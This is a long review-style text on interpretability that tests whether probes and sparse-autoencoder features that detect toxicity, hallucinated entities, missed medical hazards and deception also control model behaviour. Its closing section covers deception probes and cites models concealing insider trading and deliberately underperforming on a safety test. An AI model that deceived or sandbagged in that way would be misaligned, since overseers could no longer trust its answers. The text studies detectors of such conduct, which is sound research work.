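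With the neural network probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their similar heatmaps are not independent evidence about the language model, because all three methods explain the same probe and can reproduce its errors.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences with a known difference. In some they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and in others they deleted the only emotional word. SHAP identified the features affected by additions with an AUROC of 0.79, but its AUROC for deletions was only 0.52, close to guessing. Yet GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77 percent of the deletions. For additions the figure was 70 percent, so this measure of behavior is noisy and may make the attributions look worse than they are. Heatmaps have a similar weakness, since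 they can color only the words that are present, while a model may go wrong because a warning or qualification is missing.

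## Toxicity features tested against random labels and random models

Some gates trigger on individual SAE features, which come with readable names, so an engineer can explain why a gate fired with a word like "profanity" instead of a list of weights. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used such gates in *Breaking Bad Tokens* to make two small language models less toxic, and they count this "auditability" as an advantage over retraining the model. A name like "profanity" is a claim about what the activations contain (claim 2), and comparisons with random labels and random models can show how much evidence supports it.

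### A gate with named triggers

An SAE computes the activation of each feature f from the model's activations h, typically as

a_f = max(0, w_f·h + b_f)

It then approximates h as the sum of a_f·d_f over all the features, plus a constant. Each feature therefore has one direction for detection, w_f, and another for steering, d_f.

Goyal and colleagues used published SAEs for two layers each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 SAEs have about 25,000 features per layer. To find the toxic features, the researchers ran a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through the model and took the ten features that fired on the most tokens. They then read each feature's description on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, and discarded the irrelevant ones, leaving three to eight per layer.

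The most selective version of the gate steers one token at a time:

h ← h − sum over features f of α_f·m_f·d_f, where m_f = 1 if w_f·h > θ_f, otherwise 0

The paper describes the threshold θ_f as a tenth of the feature's highest observed activation and the strength α_f as 0.5 to 2.5 times that activation. Suppose the highest activation is 50 and α_f is twice that. A token that scores 6 crosses the threshold, and the gate subtracts 100 units of d_f, the same as for a token that scores 50. Coloring tokens by feature activation would show where the gate fired but not how much it subtracted. The researchers also tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found no significant difference. That would be surprising if these were really fractions of the highest activation, because few tokens should come close to it.

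The test used 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations. Steering every token of GPT-2 along a single feature brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above. But at strengths of 1.5 and above, almost all the output was incoherent, and gibberish may score as harmless because it has no meaning. Gated steering kept GPT-2 more fluent but removed less toxicity. Steering only the tokens that triggered the gate left average toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than steering every token of any text that contained a trigger. Gemma mostly stayed fluent, and at high strengths gated steering reduced its toxicity more than any of five competing methods did. None of the five used randomly chosen features, so the comparison doesn't show whether the named features mattered.

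A language model usually names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and writing a short description. A language model then uses that description to guess which texts in a new set will activate the feature. The share of correct guesses is the feature's interpretability score. A high score means the description predicts when the feature activates, but a feature could activate predictably even in a model that has learned nothing.

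### Saliency maps from untrained networks

The idea of checking an explanation against a random model comes from work on images. A saliency map colors the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change a great deal.

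The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers. Guided Backprop and a variant of it produced nearly the same maps for trained and randomized networks, so neither method could help someone find a fault in the trained weights. Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but which pixels counted for and against the answer had become random.

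A model with two inputs illustrates how an outline can remain visible when the weights are random. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which depends only on the weights. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the first pixel is black, x₁ is 0, so the map is also 0 at that pixel, whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background therefore stays visible. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model.

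In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new classifier until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit, although this classifier did no better than chance on new images.

A saliency map that doesn't depend on a network's weights fails these tests and can't explain what training added. It may still carry information about the architecture, which Adebayo and colleagues point out already processes images in useful ways before training.

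### SAE features from untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and tested the descriptions. In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The smallest random models scored relatively worse.

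A further control replaced each token's usual input vector to the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector every time it occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance. The measure does respond to structure, but that structure may already be in the text before the model processes it.

Heap and colleagues offer a partial defense of the features on these grounds, and for a single layer the argument takes two lines. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active features z, plus noise:

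x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by a matrix of random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD, but the same few features are active. A feature that is active only for a particular swear word is still active only for that word, and an SAE may be able to find it. A full transformer is more complicated, but in toy experiments random two-layer networks also preserved this kind of structure or even strengthened it. An SAE feature named after a swear word could therefore have an accurate name even in a model that has learned nothing about insults.

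Features in later layers of trained models did fire on a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract content, while those in random models still fired on only one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess games in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Language may be unusually easy for random networks because single words already carry so much meaning.

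This suggests a better test of a toxicity feature than its interpretability score. The experimenter would use swear words to select features in a copy of Gemma with random weights, as in the trained model, then run both sets of features on hostile sentences without swear words, such as "Go back where you came from". Features that respond only to swear words should not fire on these sentences in either model. If the trained model's features fired and the random model's didn't, training must have contributed something to the score.

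### Random parts inside the SAE

Researchers can also randomize parts of the SAE and leave the language model intact. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, on how well single features identify concepts such as sentiment. They did as well as fully trained SAEs at editing facts (0.73 compared with 0.72), for example changing the country the model gives for Paris without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

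The version that matched the trained SAEs most consistently was only partly random. Training could change each steering direction d_f as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Up to 36 percent of the direction's squared length could therefore come from training (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 at settings where the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. With fixed detection weights w_f instead, only about 30 percent of features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

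All these SAEs also read the activations of a trained model, so a feature with a random direction may still carry information that the model learned. But the comparison weakens the idea that a well-named feature must be one of the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Searching 25,000 features for the ten that best match a list of swear words also benefits from having so many to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

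### Subtracting the accuracy on random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity to detect probes that do well by memorizing their training examples. The probes used the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Because these labels are random, a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorizing its label.

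| Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The neural network is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but it can also learn 92.8 percent of an arbitrary labeling, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The comparison between layers also changes, because layer 1's slightly higher accuracy may come only from making individual words easier to recognize.

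An experimenter could run the same check on a token-level toxicity probe, labeling random words "toxic" at the same rate as people label words toxic. The gate in Breaking Bad Tokens has no fitted probe, but the experimenter could randomize how its features are selected by replacing the swear words with random words, picking features by the same rule and steering with them.

Low selectivity has more than one possible explanation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model. The probe reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it last among the probes compared, but the paper's other evidence ranked it first. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The activations identify words, which is most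 of what the control task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. More bits are needed when learning to predict the labels takes a complicated probe or many examples, and the measure doesn't need the careful probe tuning that selectivity does.

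Researchers can also choose the random labels to rule out a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

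The equivalent test for toxicity shuffles labels only among occurrences of the same word. A probe that only recognizes "kill" gives similar scores to a death threat and to advice on killing a frozen program, so it would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

### Features that follow wording or format

Testing a probe against random labels doesn't show whether it has learned a real pattern other than the one it is named for. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell from Qwen3-14B's activations whether a problem called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). The probe was 100 percent accurate, but each kind of problem came from its own dataset, so the probe could have been recognizing the dataset's vocabulary or layout.

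To test this, the researchers removed the part of the activations that they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, and they concluded that it had detected only format. That conclusion is too strong. Each kind of reasoning had its own dataset, so removing the dataset's influence also made the average activations for the three kinds nearly the same. This would leave a linear probe little to separate them by even if the model did represent the kinds of reasoning. The study shows that the perfect score was uninformative, which is a narrower claim than the one in its title.

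Using several datasets for each kind of reasoning and testing the probe on datasets left out of its training would distinguish between the two explanations. Shah and colleagues' harm probes have the same problem.

Another way to test a feature's name is to change the text directly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected SAE features that fired more on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few tokens associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. The inserted tokens activated 45 to 90 percent of the candidate features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the rest, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that suppressed them while keeping the meaning. A name such as "reasoning" was too broad for these features,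 even though it fitted the examples that had suggested it.

Toxicity features selected with a list of swear words probably have the same weakness, and one of Goyal and colleagues' experiments offers some evidence of this. They asked an instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and about why slurs are harmful. With the gate on, its answers stayed informative, but it censored or garbled some mentions of the words. The researchers consider this the ideal outcome. It also suggests that the gate fires on the words even when nobody is using them as insults, in which case "profanity" would be a better name for the features than "toxicity". That may still be enough for a filter meant to stop swearing.

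### Numerical noise near the threshold

Even a well-named score may differ when it is computed twice on the same input. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the model's numbers are added.

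Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often varying the batch size and number format changed the verdicts of sentiment and spam probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Between runs, 0.076 percent of verdicts differed when the probes read the prompt, and 2.8 percent differed by the twentieth generated token.

Most of the increase came from the model writing different words. In a common 16-bit format (bfloat16), runs with different batch sizes had produced different tokens by token 20 in 25 percent of cases, although the model always chose the most probable token. Where the recorded tokens differed, 12.9 percent of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15 percent where they matched. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

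Most of the verdicts that changed had scores close to the decision threshold, and about as many changed in each direction. The changes therefore mostly cancelled out, and accuracy moved by only 0.31 points at token 20. Khatri expects the verdicts of safety probes to change more often, because these probes operate at low false-alarm rates and on harder examples, where more scores lie near the threshold.

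The effect of a small score change near the threshold depends on the gate. Steering strength hardly changes when a DSAS score moves from 0.499 to 0.501. With the SAE gate, a token that crosses the threshold goes from no steering to a push larger than the feature's usual activation, which can change the words that follow and their scores. To explain later why an on/off gate fired (claim 1), an engineer needs the score recorded at the time, because a recomputed score may fall on the other side of the threshold.

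Rounding can make SafeRI's gated and original replies diverge before the gate first opens. The experimenter can avoid this by starting the gate-off continuation with the gated run's words up to that point as fixed text.

### Learned features the model may not use

A score that passes tests against random weights and random labels, and still works when the format changes, depends on something this model learned. That is good evidence for claim 2, but it doesn't show that later layers use what the score measures, and a readable name doesn't help decide whether they do.

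Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 SAEs across three models. SAEs with more interpretable features tended to steer better, but the rank correlation was only 0.30. At that correlation, the more interpretable SAE in a pair steers better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

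The removal test in *Breaking Bad Tokens* is more direct evidence. Setting a toxicity feature to zero lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, so the models probably used something that these features carry. To judge how specific the effect is, the experimenter would also have to remove random features that fire equally often on the same prompts. If that lowered toxicity in GPT-2 by 0.10, for example, most of the 0.14 drop would not be specific to the toxicity feature. A second control would be to run the model with the SAE attached but nothing removed, because the SAE's imperfect reconstruction can change the output by itself.

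## Hallucination detectors that recognize made-up entities but barely control the answer

A language model hallucinates when it presents false information as fact, for example by citing a court case that never happened. Probes detect such inventions well, so hallucination is a good test of whether accurate detection makes it possible to control the answer. A model's activations may clearly distinguish an invented country from a real one, which supports claim 2, even if the model still names a capital for the invented country. Claim 4 is about whether the detected signal influences the answer.

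### Scoring every token of a long answer

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They collected long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and label it as supported or not. If the search found too little information, they counted the entity as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with 84 percent of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted errors in other texts, the labeling procedure caught 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities.

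A label covers a whole span of text, although the error may lie in only part of it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the "02" is wrong. The probe computes σ(w·h + b) at every token, and the score of a span is the highest value within it. During training, the emphasis shifts from the individual tokens to this maximum:

loss = (1 − ω) × error over all tokens + ω × error of each span's highest score

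Here ω rises from 0 to 1. By the end, every token in a supported name must score low, but an invented name needs only one high-scoring token, and the labels don't determine which one. A token shaded dark in a color-coded answer therefore doesn't reliably show which part of the name is wrong.

The linear probe leaves the model unchanged. A second version also trains a LoRA adapter, which alters the activations before the probe reads them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the table compares the AUROC of both versions with that of the best of three uncertainty measures, such as how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

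| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the supported entities in LongFact, the LoRA probe caught 72 percent of the hallucinated ones.

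These probes also worked on text written by a different model, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the original. The model reading the text has no access to the activations of the model that wrote it, so much of the score must reflect information in the text itself, such as whether a name fits the surrounding facts. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that the score captures what led the model that wrote the text to invent the name.

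### Stopping an answer when the score is high

Obeso and colleagues also built a gate that stopped the model as soon as any token scored above a threshold and substituted a reply such as "I don't know". On short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of questions that Llama 3.3 70B attempted from 76.1 to 19.1 percent and raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 27.9 to 50.4 percent. Out of 1,000 questions, wrong answers would fall from about 549 to 95 (by 83 percent) and correct ones from 212 to 96 (by 55 percent). The researchers consider this loss of correct answers too high for practical use.

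This gate needs detection but not control, because it discards the model's answer. It would work just as well if the model didn't use the information the probe reads.

The probes in this experiment included adapters, which can change the model they are meant to monitor. In Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter trained only for detection lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 70.9 to 63.4 percent. A judge model preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's in only 35.9 percent of comparisons. Penalizing changes to the model's next-token probabilities prevented this damage and lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.890, still well above the linear probe's 0.854.

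Some weakly constrained adapters also seemed to make the model more cautious. When a user asked for evidence that collagen helps arthritis, the original model cited several studies in full. The adapted model also named studies, but added in its reference list that it couldn't find them. Obeso and colleagues present such cases as anecdotes and saw them only when the probe read the last layer.

If the adapter runs while the model writes, the score measures the adapted model and may not show what the original model would have done (claim 3). The score is also weaker evidence about the original model's activations (claim 2), because training changed the activations to make hallucinations easier to detect.

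### A perfect detector of invented entities

Galeone and Ettorre asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B model 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two groups with a cross-validated AUROC of 1.000. Yet Gemma made up answers about roughly 70 percent of the invented entities.

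The probe may respond partly to odd-looking names, so its perfect AUROC doesn't have to mean that the model has assessed its own knowledge. The length of the entity's input vector, measured before the first layer, already classified 83 percent of the entities correctly. One attention head also separated obscure real entities from famous ones with an AUROC of 0.993, but obscure names are also rarer in text, so the head may be responding to how common a name is.

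The researchers built two detecting directions. The first is the average activations for invented entities minus the average for real ones. The second uses the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. This matrix has a row for each token, and adding that row to the activations makes the token more likely. The direction is the average row for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average row for confident ones such as "Paris". A refusal direction, built the same way as the second, contrasts words like "No" and "cannot" with words like "Yes".

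They then tried to make Gemma stop inventing answers:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the detecting direction made from opening words | Invented answers fell from about 70 to 40 percent |
| Add the difference between average activations | Invented answers increased |
| Amplify an SAE feature for unfamiliar names up to 50 times | No change in refusals |
| Switch off the 500 most discriminating neurons in layer 15 | No change in behavior |

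The SAE feature would have made a convincing trigger because it fired on 88 percent of the invented entities and none of the real ones.

The one partial success is also weak evidence that recognizing a fake name controls the answer. Galeone and Ettorre added a direction consisting of words that open cautious replies, and they added it close to the output, in layers 20 to 25 of 26. This would make those words more likely even if the activations contained no information about whether Norlandia exists.

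### How much the angle shows

The detecting direction made from opening words has a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction (an angle of about 83 degrees). For the difference between averages, the cosine is −0.06. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, positive or negative, so 0.12 is small but above chance. The first cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four instruction-tuned models tested, and Galeone and Ettorre take this consistency as evidence that their choice of words didn't produce it.

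The word lists suggest a simpler explanation. Both directions have "I" on the positive side and "The" on the negative side, while "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. The detecting direction averages five words on each side and the refusal direction four. If the rows for different words were equally long and otherwise unrelated, the shared words alone would give

cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11

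The same lists served for every model, so much of the agreement between models could come from this overlap.

Galeone and Ettorre also rotated the detecting direction 15 degrees toward refusal:

new direction = cos 15° × detecting direction + sin 15° × perpendicular part of refusal direction

On 30 new questions with obviously invented names, adding this direction raised refusals from 40 to 73 percent. On 30 subtler ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", refusals rose from 13 to 60 percent. The model mistakenly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities. The steering clearly worked, but the baseline was no steering, so these results don't show that the rotation helped. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the model refused 17 questions with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

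### JSON formatting, where one direction detects and controls

When asked for data in JSON, Gemma always put it inside a code fence, a pair of markers made of backticks. Galeone and Ettorre computed a direction by subtracting the output row for the fence from the output row for an opening brace, which is how clean JSON begins. This direction distinguished fenced from clean replies. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the fence from every reply to a set of simple arithmetic questions, and all the replies were valid JSON with correct answers. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

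The close match follows largely from how the direction was constructed. In the last layers, the score along it is roughly the difference between the model's scores for the brace and the fence as the next token. The detector therefore measures the choice between these two tokens just before the model makes it, and adding the direction changes that same difference. By contrast, no single next token corresponds to whether a country exists.

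This case is also one reason why Galeone and Ettorre deny that the angle predicts how well a behavior can be steered. When they built a formatting detector from average activations instead, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls the format, as it was for hallucination. The same measurement therefore gives a cosine near zero both for formatting, which is easy to steer, and for hallucination, which is hard to steer. Llama 3.2 1B is further evidence against using the angle this way. Its cosine was 0.20, yet it refused all the questions about invented entities without any steering.

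They propose checking instead whether the direction that controls a behavior also detects it. The formatting direction does, with an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction separates real from invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This comparison describes the two cases better than the angle does, but two behaviors are too few to show that it would predict success for other behaviors.

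### Why many directions detect equally well

The angle is also hard to interpret because more than one direction works as a detector. Galeone and Ettorre's two detectors both have an AUROC near 1, but the cosine between them is only 0.11. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the examples, so every direction along which the two groups don't overlap gets a perfect score.

In the topic and intent example, either coordinate alone perfectly separated the two training examples, although the coordinates are perpendicular and only intent affected the behavior. A language model has thousands of coordinates, and an unfamiliar name can change many of them.

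A probe may even use a coordinate that is unrelated to whether an entity is real. If one coordinate, a, contains the signal plus some noise and another, b, contains only the same noise, then a − b recovers the signal exactly. The best probe is therefore a − b, but adding this direction to the activations also lowers b, which contains no signal. The average activations for real and made-up entities differ only in a, so the difference between these averages would be a better steering direction.

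Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this effect in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a series of directions ranging from a noise-canceling probe to the difference between averages, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference between averages had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a similar result, though only from a pilot in one model, where the difference between averages had a steady effect in both directions and the probe's weights had a weaker, irregular one.

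Sadeghi and Becker also constructed an "unknown" direction from questions that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts, then added it while the model answered. They counted the change in "I don't know" replies among questions that the model had previously got wrong:

| Model | Inconsistent wrong answers | Same, with a random direction | Consistent wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 points | +7 points | +5 points |
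| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 points | +9 points | +4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 points | +1 point | +2 points |

An answer counted as consistent if the model repeated it in at least four of five further samples. Steering mostly affected answers that were already inconsistent, so it did little about confident hallucinations. The "unknown" direction may also largely represent the coming refusal instead of missing knowledge, because the models already declined to answer between 68 and 92 percent of the questions used to define it.

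Sadeghi and Becker then used a probe to choose which questions to steer. For the same loss of correct answers, steering only those questions increased "I don't know" replies on the inconsistent errors more than steering every question did. The increase was 29 points compared with 25 in Llama, 25 compared with 12 in Qwen, and 17 compared with 15 in Gemma.

### What a failed addition test leaves open

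When adding a direction doesn't change the answer, the model may still use the signal. Suppose a later layer computes

refusal = max(0, u − c)

where u measures how unfamiliar an entity is and c measures how strongly the prompt calls for an answer. With u = 2 and c = 10, adding 5 to u leaves refusal at 0, while adding 9 raises it to 1. An experiment that stopped at 5 would wrongly suggest that u has no influence.

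The model may also use the signal at another layer or token. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found an SAE feature in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that activates on unfamiliar players, movies, cities and songs. Adding the feature's direction at the end of an entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message made the instruction-tuned model refuse nearly all of 100 questions. Editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along this direction greatly reduced refusals.

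They also found a mechanism, which involves attention heads in later layers that normally retrieve facts about an entity from the last token of its name. Adding the feature made these heads attend to that token less. Two of the most important heads are in layers 18 and 20. Galeone and Ettorre's additions in layers 20 to 25 may have come too late to affect this step, and amplifying a feature at layer 22 came too late.

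The interventions also differed in strength. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the activations, whereas the vectors Galeone and Ettorre added along their main directions were about a fifth as long. The larger addition may cause refusals that the feature wouldn't cause at its normal strength. The weight edit is better evidence that the model relies on this direction, because it removes the direction instead of adding an unusually large amount of it.

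Changing activations also controlled behavior in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave the model multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. Steering strongly against this direction made the model abstain on 66.5 percent of questions, while steering strongly along it reduced abstention to 7.0 percent.

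This shows that the direction can control abstention, but not necessarily that it represents confidence. The researchers selected the examples by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction may include a tendency to abstain. A further analysis attributes 67 percent of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it measures that shift as a change in the same gap, which largely determines whether the model abstains.

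In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models along a detecting direction at six strengths and didn't turn a single hallucination into a correct answer. They acknowledge that either the direction or the way they applied it could be at fault, since they intervened at only one layer and one position. They also counted only correct answers as successes. A model can't supply a fact it never learned, however well it detects the gap, so counting refusals would have been a fairer test of control.

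*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) also found that steering along a detecting direction failed. When the researchers removed the direction instead, later layers rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. The paper proposes that a push has no lasting effect unless it carries the activations across a curved boundary, similar to the threshold in the formula above. A single direction may describe such a boundary poorly. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) report that a small neural network detected hallucinated entities better than a linear probe (AUROC 0.953 versus 0.902). They print the same figures for accuracy, so the exact values are doubtful.

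Successful steering needs checking too. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studies AI agents that refer to web page elements that don't exist. The effect of steering with a probe's weights depended on the prompt's format, so the researchers conclude that the vector had captured something about format as well as hallucination.

### Missed emergencies in medical triage

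In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B recognized 65 of the hazards (45 percent) in its replies. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

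The two figures measure different things. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above the others across all thresholds, whereas 45 percent is the share of hazards that the model reported at whatever threshold its replies imply. The probe could also have used who wrote a case as a shortcut. Doctors wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A detector that recognized only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe did much better than that, but its AUROC within each half would be a more reliable measure.

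The model had also missed fewer hazards than it seemed. The researchers searched its replies for keywords, but the search overlooked advice phrased in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the share of hazards counted as recognized from 45 to 73 percent, so about 40 of the 79 apparent misses were scoring errors.

Using the original search, Basu and colleagues tested four ways of correcting the misses. The first used Steerling-8B, a model designed to work through named medical concepts, and the other three used Qwen. The table gives the best setting of each method, plus a random control for the first:

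| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard-related SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Suppressing hazard concepts was no better than suppressing random ones. The SAE result may reflect the SAE more than Qwen. The researchers trained the SAE on just these 400 cases, and it used about 1,455 features per token, whereas an SAE should use only a few.

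The last two methods are almost the same, since both add the average activations for recognized hazards minus the average for missed ones. At layer 23, this direction had a cosine of 0.50 with the detection direction, which separates hazardous from harmless cases. The study therefore did not test whether adding the detection direction would correct the errors.

The correction at layer 23 had to be strong to work. At a tenth of the strength in the table, it corrected five misses and lost five correct detections, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. At half the strength, it gained a net ten cases, while a random direction lost a net six, so the direction had some specific effect. But the researchers computed the direction from the same cases they tested it on, which probably makes the gain look larger than it would be on new patients. Some of the corrections may also be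 changes in wording that the keyword search happened to recognize.

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. The monitor would need accurate scores on new patients but would not need to steer the model, as with the gate that replaces a hallucinated answer with "I don't know".

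## A truth detector taken apart into features

Developers have proposed the same kind of separate monitor for lies. A reader can see a missed emergency in the reply, but a good lie reads like an honest answer, so developers hope to find signs of lying in the model's activations. Tests from 2026 cast doubt on what these deception probes detect. One study split a truth probe into components to find out which ones affect the model's answers.

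### The same words under two personas

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, introduced the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. In each training pair, the model's reply is the same true statement, but it follows an instruction to pretend to be honest in one copy and deceptive in the other. The researchers leave out the reply's last five tokens, so it might stop at "The blue whale is the", where it could still turn out true or false. The probe learns to use the activations at each remaining token to tell which instruction came before the reply. It scores a new reply by averaging the scores of its tokens.

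Averaging the score over a reply can miss a short lie. If five tokens of a 100-token reply score 4 and the rest score 0, the reply averages 0.2, less than an honest reply whose tokens all score 0.3.

The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on replies in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. But it sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and Natarajan and colleagues attribute some of its errors to spurious correlations in the training data. They also report that such probes flagged fiction and role-play in later tests, so the score may partly track text about deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain that a test could miss this problem if researchers label a reply deceptive only when the model's written reasoning mentions a plan to deceive, because a probe that merely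 recognizes such language would pass.

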